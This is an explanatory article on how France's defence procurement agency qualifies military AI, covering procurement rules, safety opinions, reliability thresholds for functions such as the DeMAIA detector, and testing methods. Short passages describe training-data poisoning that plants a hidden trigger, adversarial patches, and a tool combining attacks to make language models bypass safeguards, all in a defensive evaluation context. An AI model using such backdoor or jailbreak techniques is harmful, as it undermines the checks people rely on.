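# How France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, tests and qualifies military AI

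## The DGA's role and what qualifying a military system means

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) is the procurement and technical directorate of the French armed forces ministry. It buys the forces' vehicles, ships, aircraft, missiles and military software, and checks that industry delivers what the state ordered. Its mandate comes from the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2009-1180 du 5 octobre 2009*, which later governments have amended. Under the decree, the head of the DGA, the délégué général pour l'armement, runs armament projects, is responsible for the phase in which industry builds the equipment, and has experts carry out the assessments, evaluations and tests each project needs. The chief of the defence staff leads on defining the military need beforehand and on using the equipment afterwards, and the DGA contributes to both.

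*L'IA enjeux de défense*, the Ministère des Armées' press kit for the AI Action Summit, reports more than 400 AI use cases across the ministry, from bare ideas to tools that the forces already use. An AI tool that is part of an armament project goes through the same sequence of steps as a radio or a truck, because the ministry has one set of rules for all armament projects.

### From specification to service

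Those rules are in the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction N° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* (2019), which the DGA still cited as its reference in December 2024. A project has three phases: preparation, realisation and use. A joint team follows the project, with one leader from the military staff and one from the DGA.

During preparation, the military staff describes the functions and military effects it needs and illustrates them with operational scenarios. The team then compares possible designs and decides what performance to expect from each system. Lawyers and engineers also check the project against national regulations and, through a legal review, against France's international commitments. Preparation ends with a single specification shared by the staff, the DGA and industry. This specification is the most important part of the stage because qualification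 consists of comparing the finished product with it.

In the realisation phase, the manufacturer develops the system, and the DGA and the forces agree on a common plan of tests and trials. The prime contractor, the company responsible for the whole system, runs the industrial part of that plan and assembles the file of evidence, so much of the proof comes from the supplier. The DGA can take over the burden of proof in some cases, such as when a regulation requires it, when the contractor lacks the equipment or competence, or when a check involves other military systems that the contractor cannot obtain. At the end, the DGA declares the system qualified and fixes the qualified configuration, which is the exact version of the product that the qualification covers. It then accepts the products, and ownership passes to the state. From then on, the DGA maintains the qualified definition, and the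 project team tracks how any later change affects it.

A qualified system enters service only when the chief of staff of the army, navy or air force approves it, after any extra trials that branch wants to run. The chief of staff considers whether the whole chain works, whether a doctrine for using the system exists, whether support is in place and whether staff have been trained, so a system that meets every requirement can still be delayed if its doctrine isn't ready.

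The instruction has two exceptions that affect AI. For products the ministry buys off the shelf, a check against regulatory requirements replaces qualification, and the DGA measures specific aspects of performance only if the forces request it and give reasons. For software, the contractor can commit to work of a stated kind and complexity instead of a finished product at a fixed price. The ministry orders this work step by step because nobody can specify the whole need at the outset, so some requirements may still be changing when the software is tested.

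### Evaluation, qualification and certification

An invented example shows the difference between evaluation, qualification and certification. Suppose the army orders a thermal camera for an armoured vehicle, and the specification requires it to show a standing person at two kilometres in light rain. Engineers evaluate the camera by measuring its performance on a test range, where it manages 2.4 kilometres in dry weather and 1.8 in light rain. The DGA then compares these measurements with the requirement. Qualification is the DGA's finding that a system meets its specification for a given use, so it cannot qualify this camera, which falls short in light rain. Meanwhile, a recognised laboratory may have certified that the camera conforms to an electrical safety standard. That certification is valid, but it does not cover how far the camera can see in rain.

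The Ministère des Armées instruction also allows evaluations beyond those needed for qualification, for example to learn how the camera behaves in fog even though the specification does not mention fog.

### Who vouches for safety

In December 2024, the head of the DGA set out a specific procedure for safety within this process in the *Circulaire N° 2024/118/ARM/DGA/D relative à l'exercice de l'autorité technique*. Safety here means reducing to an acceptable level the risk that a system causes illness, poisoning, injury, death or damage to property, whether it is working normally or has malfunctioned in a foreseeable way.

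The DGA's "technical authority" gives opinions on that risk. It consists of the heads of the DGA's technical departments, whom the head of the DGA appoints and authorises to sign. For each armament project, the DGA's technical service chooses one of them as lead, based on the main engineering difficulties, the main risks over the next two to five years, and the system's functions. Those who prepare and validate an opinion work separately from the team that runs the project. This separation matters a good deal because the same DGA directorate manages armament projects and pronounces their qualification.

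Project managers can consult the technical authority at four points:

- before the purchase, for help in writing the safety requirements;
- before design begins, to learn what evidence it will want to see;
- after the design is complete and the qualification tests are over;
- during use, for instance to extend a system's life or deal with an incident.

They can also decide not to consult it, in which case they take responsibility for safety themselves and must record the decision and their reasons. The technical authority normally gives no opinion on an unmodified commercial product used as its maker intended, though it can choose to intervene.

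The technical authority examines a safety file that the project managers compile from government and industrial evidence. It considers hazards inherent in the system, such as explosives or toxic materials; hazards that arise in training, in combat or near civilians; and hazards caused directly by a failure. If the file is insufficient, the lead can call on DGA test centres or outside experts. The opinion must be clear to non-specialists. It states its assumptions, any limits or prohibitions on use and, as far as possible, what could happen if someone ignores them. If the lead cannot address a question satisfactorily, the opinion must state this explicitly.

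Once the system is in use, the military authority using it becomes responsible for respecting the opinion. That authority may depart from the opinion on its own responsibility when military circumstances justify it, particularly if doing so lowers the overall risk. The technical authority must be told of any departure so that it can assess the effect on the system and request corrections. The technical authority can also revise its opinion in response to field reports, and project managers can restart the whole procedure when the system changes.

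The circular does not mention AI, but it covers software, so it applies to systems containing AI. It describes the people exposed to hazards as the crew, the operators and friendly troops nearby. That description suits a gun that might explode or a vehicle that might roll over, but it suits some AI errors less well. If software misidentifies a tractor as a tank, the person in danger is the farmer, who may be several kilometres away, and it is unclear how far a safety opinion would cover that kind of error.

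### What is different about a learned system

The Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) divides AI into two main branches, rule-based reasoning and learning from large datasets. The ordinary qualification process is harder to apply to the second.

Suppose the thermal camera now has software that draws a box around every vehicle in view. Writing rules for what a vehicle looks like in a thermal image, at every angle and in all weathers, is nearly impossible. Developers instead gather many thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles; these are the training data. They also set up a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program gives the model an image, compares its boxes with the human marks, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained model can then take a new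 image and produce an output, in this case a set of boxes, usually with a score for each. The engineers chose the data, the form of the model and the training method, but nobody wrote code that defines a tank. Whatever the model has learned about tanks is spread across its values, so an inspector cannot check the program against the specification by reading it. Qualification therefore depends mostly on trials, and a model that passes them can still fail on images unlike the ones in the trials.

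### The ministry's AI documents and what they bind

The 2019 report was the ministry's first strategy for defence AI. It commits the ministry to qualifying every operational military system before it enters service, so that the ministry can be sure of how the system behaves. It also says that trust in AI depends partly on the ministry's own ability to evaluate and certify these systems, and calls for a level of trust suited to how critical each application's function is. The report treats certification mostly as a goal for later, once standards exist, and the task force thought that a trusted outside body might eventually certify some functions.

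The report is a strategy, so it records intentions and does not have the force of an instruction. For armament projects, its promise adds less than it seems to, because Instruction 1618 already requires qualification. But the promise is hard to reconcile with that instruction's exception for off-the-shelf products, and the strategy does not specify which prevails when the product is AI.

A second strategy followed on 18 January 2024, this time as a ministerial instruction, number 500357. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, presented it that March. It aimed to speed up the use of AI across the ministry and led to the creation of AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, on 1 May 2024. Later official texts cite the instruction and describe its aims, but not what it requires for testing.

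The third document, the Ministère des Armées' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, is advice that neither the DGA nor a supplier has to follow. The Defence Ethics Committee wrote it at the minister's request and delivered it in January 2025, setting out nine principles and twelve guidelines. Two of them concern qualification directly. Principle 7 ties each system to clearly defined use cases for which it has been tested, verified and approved, "or even certified", with new checks as the system and its applications change. Guideline 2 calls for assessment and qualification at an appropriate level, in proportion to the expected benefits and the risks.

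The minister nominates the committee's 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once. The membership dating from March 2023 included Cathy Thilly-Soussan, a financial, legal and ethics adviser at the DGA, alongside academics, serving and retired officers, and a senior judge as chair. Having a member with inside knowledge of procurement probably makes the advice more practical, but it also means that the opinion is not an external audit of the DGA. Those terms have since run out, so the membership may have changed.

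The EU's AI Act of June 2024 excludes AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes, on the ground that these matters belong to the member states. The ministry therefore sets its own requirements for military AI, within French law and international humanitarian law. The committee approves of the exclusion and warns against letting civilian standards into the ministry indirectly, through AI for personnel, finance or logistics, in case they hamper operations. Because the AI Act does not apply, if a regulatory check replaces qualification for an off-the-shelf purchase, that check may cover little that is specific to AI unless the forces ask for more.

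### How the DGA and AMIAD divide the work

The DGA remains responsible for armament projects and their qualification, while AMIAD supplies AI and AI expertise. AMIAD's *Journée IA et Défense* (2024) summarises its mission as putting AI into production. DeMAIA, one of the tools AMIAD presented that year, resembles the imaginary camera above. It analyses images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and puts a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away.

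*Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) sets out AMIAD's duties. AMIAD's technical staff build AI services, advise armament projects, and may label or certify defence AI products. One unit assesses the conformity of AMIAD's own products and organises the method for evaluating outside products. AMIAD reports to the minister through an executive committee that includes the head of the DGA. Its main site, in Bruz near Rennes, is on the premises of the DGA's information technology centre.

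The director of AMIAD also holds "technical authority" for defence AI across the ministry, so two technical authorities, one for safety and one for AI, could have authority over the same weapon system. The DGA circular allows its experts to draw on other public bodies, so an AMIAD opinion could feed into a DGA one. But neither text contains a rule for combining the two opinions or deciding between them if they conflict. The DGA keeps its safety experts apart from project teams, whereas at AMIAD the unit that assesses conformity answers to the same deputy director as the project managers. Another deputy director, the technical one, prepares the opinions on AI and is also in charge of the engineers who develop it. Alain Droniou held this technical post in October 2026. Thierry (2026) interviewed him in *Un véritable changement de paradigme* about projects such as the command system Arcadia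 and the robotic unit Pendragon.

The DGA also needs enough specialists to qualify AI systems. In 2019 the Ministère des Armées made a first estimate that it would need about 80 people in AI-specific jobs in 2020 and about 200 in 2023, including 130 at the DGA. It also planned to have an AI architect or AI expert on the team of every armament project with an AI module. A more recent public count for the DGA is hard to find. The nearest figure is AMIAD's target of 300 staff, announced in 2024, but that agency did not exist when the ministry made its estimate, and its target gives little indication of how many people the DGA can assign to a qualification.

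More of the AI in French weapon systems may soon come from someone other than the prime contractor. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to impose open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. Allied countries are also to develop and evaluate military AI together at an international centre in Rennes, due in summer 2027 according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026). Open architectures would complicate the ordinary qualification process because the prime contractor, which assembles the evidence, would have to vouch for a system whose learned parts and their data belong to somebody else.

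## Deciding how reliable each AI function must be

In the ministry's 2019 strategy, the "juste niveau", or appropriate level of trust, is the reliability and robustness that the ministry requires of an AI application, given how critical its functions are. A single armoured vehicle might carry AI that predicts when a part will wear out, AI that suggests a route and AI that picks out people in camera images. A workshop loses some time if the maintenance tool is wrong, but someone may die if the camera software is. Demanding the same proof for both would either waste months on the maintenance tool or approve the camera software on too little evidence.

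### From functions to requirements

The Ministère des Armées describes the method in a few sentences and gives no worked example. A project team first divides the system into functions, so the maintenance tool, the route planner and the camera software are separate functions even if they run on the same computer. The team then analyses what could go wrong with each function and how serious it would be. The strategy requires this risk analysis for every application from the design stage, when engineers can still change the design easily. The team uses the analysis to identify the most critical functions, and from that derives requirements for development, qualification and monitoring in service.

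A development requirement for the camera software might be that the training images include snow and dusk, and a qualification requirement might be a minimum detection rate in trials. For monitoring, the ministry wants its systems to be able to record their sensor data, partly so that engineers can trace malfunctions.

The task force wanted development requirements, meaning rules on how engineers build the software, because it considered a simple performance check insufficient. Aviation, nuclear power and rail already had such rules. But the task force admitted that existing methods and standards for critical software did not suit neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition. So for the most critical functions, the method relied on a type of evidence that had no suitable standard in 2019.

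One possible outcome of the risk analysis is to allow only certain AI techniques for a critical function. This is feasible for the route planner, because engineers can use an algorithm that searches for a route under explicit constraints, which they can read and check. The camera software has to learn from examples, so excluding learning techniques would mean giving up the function.

The other choice is to require a person to validate the result at a given step. For example, if software detects an object, classifies it and then proposes it as a target, the team could require a person to confirm the classification before the proposal step. This makes the function less critical only if that person can catch the errors in practice.

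### Audits and foreign suppliers

For critical applications such as weapon systems, the Ministère des Armées considers it essential to be able to audit the algorithms and any training data, and to modify the algorithms later. A risk listed in the strategy helps explain why: someone who tampers with the training data or the model may be able to make it produce abnormal results, possibly on demand. For example, a detector could learn from doctored images to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark painted on its roof. It would pass every trial in which no vehicle carried the mark, but an auditor who examined the images might notice the tampering.

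The strategy also commits the ministry to holding systems bought abroad to a standard comparable to the one for French suppliers. This is difficult to combine with the audit requirement because, as the task force observed, generic algorithms are available to everyone, but designers carefully guard their settings, training material and data. A foreign company can refuse to open them, and the strategy does not specify whether the ministry should then reject the system or accept other evidence. The word "comparable" probably leaves room for other evidence, such as longer trials, but these are a poor substitute for an audit when the worry is a hidden trigger.

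The Defence Ethics Committee returned to training data in the 2025 Ministère des Armées opinion, but the text is slightly inconsistent about when that data should be controlled. In its reasoning, the committee calls for controlled training and test data in the "particular cases" where a commander or combatant needs very reliable results, whereas the guideline that follows covers AI models for the armed forces in general. The reasoning fits the idea of an appropriate level much better, since a tool for identifying spare parts hardly needs the same control over its data as a targeting tool.

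### DeMAIA in two roles

DeMAIA, AMIAD's detector for Griffon crews, shows how much the required reliability of a function depends on its use. According to the Ministère des Armées opinion, its red rectangles help the crew keep lookout, because people struggle to use the images from six cameras at once. It can pick out a person even at the edge of a forest. The figures below are invented, because the ministry's public descriptions of DeMAIA include neither error rates nor an analysis of the consequences of errors.

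When the software only assists lookout, a false alarm makes a crew member glance at a bush, but a miss can be far more serious if the person at the forest edge is about to fire. The crew may still spot him unaided, but they may not be looking if they have come to rely on the rectangles. The software should therefore draw a rectangle even on weak evidence.

Suppose the software gives each object a probability *p* of being a person, a miss does harm *M*, and a false alarm does harm *F*. On average, leaving the object unmarked does harm *pM*, and drawing a rectangle around it does harm (1 − *p*)*F*. Drawing the rectangle is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

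False rectangles are acceptable only up to a point. If the software examines one image per second from each of the six cameras, it handles 21,600 images an hour. One false rectangle per thousand images would mean about 22 an hour, which a crew could probably live with. One per hundred would mean a false rectangle about every 17 seconds, and the crew would soon ignore all the rectangles.

A hypothetical version of the software could aim a weapon at each rectangle and offer the object to a gunner as a target. A false alarm could then kill someone. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises from 2% to 80%, and the software would not mark many of the people it would have marked for the lookout. If the crew can accept neither the misses nor the false alarms, no threshold will help, and the developers need a better model. Requiring the gunner's approval reduces the danger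 but does not remove it. At 22 false rectangles an hour, a gunner who rejected 99 out of every 100 would still fire at the wrong thing once every four or five hours.

The change of role also alters what counts as an error. DeMAIA detects people, so a rectangle around a shepherd is a correct result for a lookout but a dangerous mistake for a weapon. Trials of the lookout version would have counted that rectangle as a success, so even excellent results would be little evidence that the weapon version was safe.

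### Difficulties with ranking by criticality

The method's main weakness is probably that how critical a function is depends on how it is used, which can change after the purchase even if the software does not. With DeMAIA, for example, one crew may treat a red rectangle as a reason to look more closely, while another, under fire, may treat it as a reason to shoot. The Defence Ethics Committee's list of military uses does not settle how critical the function is, because it places DeMAIA under a heading that runs from "combat decision support" to "combat decision-making" and includes guidance for firing.

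The committee also recommends, in the sixth guideline of the Ministère des Armées opinion, that AI should, where appropriate, let commanders adjust how much of a function is automatic, depending on the circumstances. That is sensible in combat, but it makes reliability requirements harder to set, because the same function could change from moderately to extremely critical within a day. The project team would have to either test every setting or apply the strictest requirements to all of them. The second option would make a simple lookout aid as expensive to qualify as a weapon cue.

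Rare failures are a separate problem because they are hard to measure and hard to weigh against other failures. Suppose a team decides that the weapon version may mistake a civilian for a target at most once in 10,000 encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 independent encounters without such a mistake. Thirty thousand images of the same shepherd would count as little more than one encounter. Even if the rate is measured well, someone must still decide how many missed ambushes are as bad as one dead shepherd. Engineers have no special authority to decide that, and the strategy does not specify who should.

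The ministry has published no table of thresholds. Neither the 2019 strategy nor the committee's opinion gives a scale of criticality levels or an acceptable error rate for any level. Internal guides may well exist, but without a public scale, outsiders cannot tell whether two project teams would give the same function the same level, or whether a team under pressure has chosen a lower one. There are good reasons to keep a weapon's exact error rates secret, but it is less obvious why the levels, and the kind of evidence each requires, should be secret too.

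### Adding benefits to the calculation

In the 2019 method, the requirement depends on the harm that a failure could do. The Defence Ethics Committee's second guideline in the Ministère des Armées opinion weighs the expected benefits as well. (This is a different idea from proportionality in the law of armed conflict, which weighs harm to civilians against military advantage.)

Once the team counts benefits, it has to compare the system with what the forces would do without it. If DeMAIA missed one person in ten and an unaided crew missed three in ten, rejecting the software would leave the crew worse off, even if its miss rate looked unacceptable judged by the harm alone. Such a gap is plausible because watching six camera feeds for hours is routine work, and the 2019 strategy repeats a common estimate, without a source, that 80% of human errors occur during routine tasks. The comparison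 can also count against a system, since a function that saves a few minutes of paperwork may not justify even a modest risk.

However large its benefits, a function must still comply with the law of armed conflict. The committee holds that not even self-defence justifies a breach, so proportionality can only adjust requirements above the legal minimum. Even there, benefits are easier to promise than to measure, and the supplier has a strong incentive to promise them. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk, as when a more sensitive weapon cue protects the crew but its false alarms endanger the shepherd.

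The best argument for proportionality is that delay also leads to deaths. The committee notes that in a saturation attack, when more threats arrive at once than people can handle, the forces must be able to automate some tasks to respond in time. It also warns that restricting a system too much can forfeit its benefits.

Recent heads of the DGA have made similar arguments about weapons in general. Patrick Pailloux, who has led the agency since November 2025, told a hearing in the lower house of parliament in April 2026 that lost ground is extremely hard and costly to make up (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 56*, 2026). His predecessor, Emmanuel Chiva, warned that an innovation that takes too long is already outclassed when it enters service (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 28*, 2024).

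Pailloux also gave a rare public figure for acceptable reliability, a success rate of 20% to 30% per interceptor drone. The DGA wanted cheap interceptors to destroy Shahed attack drones because firing Mica and Aster missiles at them was unaffordable in the long run. Manufacturers brought their drones to DGA centres, where teams tested them by day and modified them at night. The DGA decided to place orders once a few models reached that success rate and could carry their explosive safely.

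A low success rate can be acceptable for a cheap weapon because the forces can send several. If each attempt is independent, they need 11 interceptors with a 20% success rate, or 7 with a 30% rate, for a 90% chance of destroying the target. But the figure applies to a complete weapon and offers little guidance for an AI function, because repeated attempts often don't help. A detector that misses a man under a camouflage net will probably miss him in the next image too, and if every Griffon carries the same software, they may all miss him.

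Chiva's examples of accepted risk also came from outside AI. In 2024 he asked whether it is worth paying 30% more for a missile that works at −40 or −50 degrees, and said the DGA no longer applied to drones the strictest rules for crewed aircraft. He summed up the navigation rules for naval drones as staying within a controlled environment and volume. This is close to the logic of the 2019 strategy, since a machine can do less harm if it can only go to certain places.

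By June 2025, Chiva was describing "a culture of accepted risk-taking" when asked about procurement staff. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 77* (2025), he reported that the DGA had cut the requirements for a pair of long-range binoculars from 600 to 100, and for a bridging system from 750 to 450. It had also cut three weeks from the verification of one Aster component. He added that cost and delay now mattered most, though the DGA had not abandoned performance.

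These examples support proportionality as long as a project team can separate performance from safety. Pailloux accepted interceptors that usually miss but still insisted on safe explosives, and Chiva made safety requirements a condition of his point about cold-weather missiles. The forces could reasonably treat DeMAIA in its lookout role the same way, accepting an imperfect version early and improving it. In the hypothetical weapon role, the team could not separate the two, because the false alarm rate measures both performance and how often the system endangers a bystander.

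## Testing a learned system: data, robustness, transparency and performance

Once a project team has decided how reliable a function must be, the manufacturer and the DGA have to show that the system is that reliable. The Ministère des Armées task force acknowledged in 2019 that, for neural networks, neither a simple performance check nor the existing standards for critical software are enough.

### Why trials and software standards fall short

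Safety standards for critical software are designed for programs whose behaviour people have written down. DO-178C, the main standard in civil aviation, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. For the most critical functions, they must also show that their tests have run every part of that code. This works well for a hand-written autopilot. But a neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in the same order for every image, so one test image can run nearly all of it. The network's learned behaviour is stored in its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

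Performance checks need a very large number of trials, as with the hypothetical weapon version of DeMAIA. For example, if the DGA wanted 95% confidence that the camera software misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 trials without a miss, all independent and representative of real use. At a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* such trials without a miss is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at *n* ≈ 3,000. A single miss would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700. If each trial takes ten minutes with a vehicle and a person on a test range, 3,000 trials take 500 hours.

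The result is also only an average over the conditions in the trials. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 trials take place in snow, and the software misses one person in 20 in snow but nobody in other weather. Its average miss rate is 1 in 2,000, well within the requirement, but it would still miss one person in 20 on a winter deployment. It also has about a one-in-five chance of completing the snow trials without a miss.

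One remedy is to test each condition separately, which for ten conditions takes about 30,000 trials, or 5,000 hours on the range. Having 95% confidence in all ten results at once takes about 53,000 trials. Even then, the results no longer apply if the battlefield differs from the test data, for example because the enemy has adopted a new kind of camouflage net. The DGA therefore also needs evidence about how engineers built the system and how it behaves outside the conditions they tested.

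### What the European white paper adds

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a European Defence Agency (EDA) white paper on what that evidence might be. It is "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry, and is not binding on either. Most of the named authors and contributors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and none work for the DGA. They know the engineering well but are not independent, because their employers will have to supply the evidence.

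Engineers often draw development as a V, working down from the requirements to the parts, then back up through tests of the parts and of the whole. The EDA, following work in civil aviation, uses a W instead. On a development computer, engineers define the conditions of use, organise the data, train the model and test it. They then adapt the model to the computer on the vehicle or aircraft and test it again there. The second test matters because a small onboard computer may need a smaller model. Engineers can shrink the model by removing some of its values or storing them less precisely, and either step may change its outputs.

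The EDA also wants engineers to test the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. If that software shrinks each image to save time, a person three kilometres away may no longer be visible in the image the model receives. Standards such as DO-178C can still apply to the ordinary software that runs the finished model.

The white paper's other main argument is that AI shifts the balance from evidence gathered before deployment towards monitoring in use. During a mission, software could check that camera images still resemble those the engineers planned for. If they did not, the system could alert the crew, switch to a backup or turn off some functions. This would probably catch fog or a broken lens. It would be much less useful when the images look normal but the model misses someone, because the monitor would have to detect the person itself. Monitoring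 also uses scarce computing power, and the DGA would have to test the monitor too. Suppliers have an interest in this shift because they might have less to prove before delivery.

### Data that match the mission

The EDA calls a dataset representative when its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs. If a third of patrols take place at dusk, about a third of the test images should too. This mix suits estimates of average performance, but it may include very few of the rare and dangerous cases. The test set therefore needs extra images of snow or camouflage, with a separate score for each condition.

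The Ministère des Armées task force named unrepresentative training data as one cause of grossly wrong results. Its examples of such results included Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, which in 2018 matched 28 of the 535 members of the US Congress with criminals. It also warned that results will be unsatisfactory if training data are missing, inaccessible, too few or unrelated to the intended use.

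The armed forces have plenty of raw data. A single Rafale fighter produces 40 terabytes an hour, according to the ministry. But people have to label the data before use, and some of the most important events, such as ambushes, are rare. The EDA describes military data as scarce, incomplete or too specific. It also notes that secrecy limits who can use them and that a new theatre can make an old dataset obsolete. Civilian data do not make up for these shortages, because civilian companies do not develop processing for military infrared, radar or sonar data.

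One response is to generate artificial images. The EDA accepts this for training but wants measurable indicators that the images represent the field accurately. Artificial images are riskier as test data. If the same simulator produces the training and test images, a model can learn a quirk of the simulator, such as unnaturally sharp shadows, and score well on both. Only real images would expose the problem. The ministry considered it indispensable to be able to test algorithms on its own real data when evaluating them for operational use.

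The DGA also needs to know where the data came from and who has changed them. The EDA recommends recording a dataset's origin and every transformation, which would help an auditor look for tampering that plants a hidden trigger in a model. Test data need further protection, because a supplier that obtains the test images can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then reflects what the model has memorised. The simplest safeguard is to keep the images secret from the supplier, but this makes it harder for the supplier to find out why its system failed.

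The 2019 strategy warns that an outsider may be able to reconstruct sensitive training data from a model. A detector that passes every trial could therefore still reveal something about the images it was trained on if an enemy captured the vehicle carrying it.

### Robustness to the unfamiliar, to attack and to failure

The EDA defines robustness as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of trials could demonstrate. A more testable idea in the white paper is the operational design domain, the specific conditions in which an AI component should work. These conditions change slowly and with plenty of notice for an airliner, but in war the enemy changes them on purpose.

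In the EDA's example, enemy troops cover their anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The detector on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it may stop finding the batteries. The EDA proposes retraining the model before the next mission, which leaves the authorities very little time to approve the new version.

The white paper gives surprisingly little weight to deception. It uses the example of tanks painted pink and treats such tricks as a remote concern while AI still lacks basic abilities, such as driving a vehicle across country without GPS. It makes sense to get the basics right first, but for a military detector they include recognising a weapon covered with branches, one of the oldest tricks in warfare.

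The French armed forces ministry has looked for tools to protect AI against deliberate attacks. In April 2025, its innovation agency and cyber command gave prizes to two of more than ten entrants in a competition on securing AI. DGA and AMIAD experts sat on the jury. *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2025) describes the winning tools.

One prize went to CEA-List, a public research laboratory, for a pair of tools against attackers who alter a system's inputs. The first, PyRAT, provides mathematical guarantees against changes too small for people to notice. For example, suppose a model computes a score of 3*a* − 2*b* from the brightness of two pixels, *a* and *b*, and reports a person if the score is above zero. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.8. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.55 − 2 ×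 0.55 = 0.55, so no attack of that size can hide the person. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.2, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Unlike trials, this kind of proof covers every possible change within the limit, including those nobody thought to try. But it applies only to small changes to the chosen inputs, so it does not cover a change as large as a snowstorm. It also does not establish that the original answer was right. Proofs are much harder to produce for large networks.

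CEA-List's second tool, PARTICUL, is for more visible changes, such as a patch stuck on an object. It finds the parts that recur in a set of data and uses them to compute a confidence score for new data. In images of trucks, the recurring parts might be wheels and windscreens, so a truck with a patch over both would get a low score. The crew could treat a low score as a warning not to rely on the result, although a truck half hidden behind a wall might get one too.

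The other winner, the company PRISM Eval, tests large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as the ministry's GenIAlly. Its BET Eval tool combines elementary attack techniques to try to make a model produce dangerous content, reveal sensitive information or bypass its safeguards. This gives testers a broad range of attacks, but a model that resists them all may still be vulnerable to others. The prize suggests that the jury found all these tools promising, but it does not mean that the DGA uses them to qualify weapon systems.

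Robustness also covers ordinary failures, such as a broken sensor or a lost radio link. The 2019 strategy says that systems with AI will have to work in a degraded mode at times, and calls for units to remain able to carry out their missions with as little AI as possible. Trials should therefore include deliberate faults. For example, testers could disconnect one of DeMAIA's six cameras and check whether the crew gets a warning or just a view with no rectangles, which could wrongly suggest that nothing is there.

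### Documentation and the "black box"

The EDA's definition of transparency includes information about a system's goals, known limitations, design choices, training methods and data. This information helps people judge the system as a whole, but it usually cannot explain an individual output.

Suppose DeMAIA draws a rectangle around a bush. If the documentation shows that few of the training images contained frost-covered bushes, an engineer has a plausible cause, but no proof that frost caused this particular rectangle. To test that, the engineer has to experiment on the image, for instance by covering parts of it and seeing how the score changes. If the score collapses when one frosted branch is covered, that branch mattered, but the engineer still does not know why the model responds to it or whether it will respond to the next frosted branch.

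This makes one of the ministry's promises hard to interpret. In 2019 the Ministère des Armées said that it needed robust and secure systems to assist soldiers and commanders without a "black box" effect. If this means that someone can explain every output, documentation will not fulfil the promise, and the task force listed opaque results among the risks of learning techniques. The promise may instead mean that the ministry must know enough about a system's design and performance to trust it. The strategy supports this more modest reading because it bases trust on rigorous design and on the ministry's ability to evaluate and certify systems. The ministry can probably keep the modest promise, but doing so would do little to help a gunner understand why the system drew a rectangle around a particular shape.

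The EDA wants systems to give users timely explanations that suit their task without overloading them. It also favours combining learned models with explicit rules. For example, a neural network could detect tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, and a written rule could then classify the object as a tank. An inspector could read the rule and a gunner could see which parts had triggered it, but the network itself would be no easier to interpret.

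### Turning a requirement into a measurement

Qualification depends on a specification, which can be hard to write for a learned system. The EDA lists "specifiability", meaning how completely a list of requirements can describe the AI component, among 45 properties to consider when assessing AI. The requirement "detect a person", for example, leaves open how engineers should score an image in which only a boot shows behind a wall. In practice, the labels on the test images settle such questions, so whoever prepares the test set writes part of the specification.

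The EDA's test sequence starts with measurable requirements, followed by training, simulation, field trials, improvement and a final validation. If engineers change the model during the improvement phase, the field results come from an older version. The final validation then needs new field trials, or at least a good argument that the old results still apply.

In 2019, the Ministère des Armées planned to rely on the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national metrology laboratory, to develop AI metrics and matching test sets. Using an outside laboratory makes sense because a supplier that writes its own test can choose one that its product will pass. The ministry wanted to evaluate the research it funds so that it could invest more wisely, and the plan did not give LNE a role in qualifying weapon systems.

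The DGA had also begun measuring AI through research competitions. One of these, MALIN, which it organised and funded with the national research agency, began in December 2017 and was due to last three years. Six teams from industry and universities competed to find a person's position without GPS, indoors and in other difficult places. They used sensors such as stereo cameras, laser scanners and magnetometers, and AI could help combine the signals or analyse a soldier's walk to reconstruct the route. The organisers held regular trials of increasing difficulty, measured each team's performance precisely and identified its strengths and weaknesses.

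Repeated trials of this kind can show where a system stops working, unlike a single pass mark. The choice of metric also matters. A system that is usually within one metre of the true position but 50 metres out after every staircase could have a respectable average error, but would be dangerous for a team clearing a building.

DEFALS, a competition on the same model, was about detecting forged images. The software had to find alterations in pictures of interiors, streets and landscapes without access to the originals. Both competitions were still running when the ministry published its strategy, which describes their design but not their results.

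A forgery detector's score can depend heavily on the proportion of forgeries in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. If half of 10,000 test images are forgeries, it flags 4,500 forgeries and 250 genuine images, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% are forgeries, as might happen in a stream of press photographs, the same detector flags 90 forgeries and 495 genuine images, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

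### Dassault's AI flight tests on the Rafale

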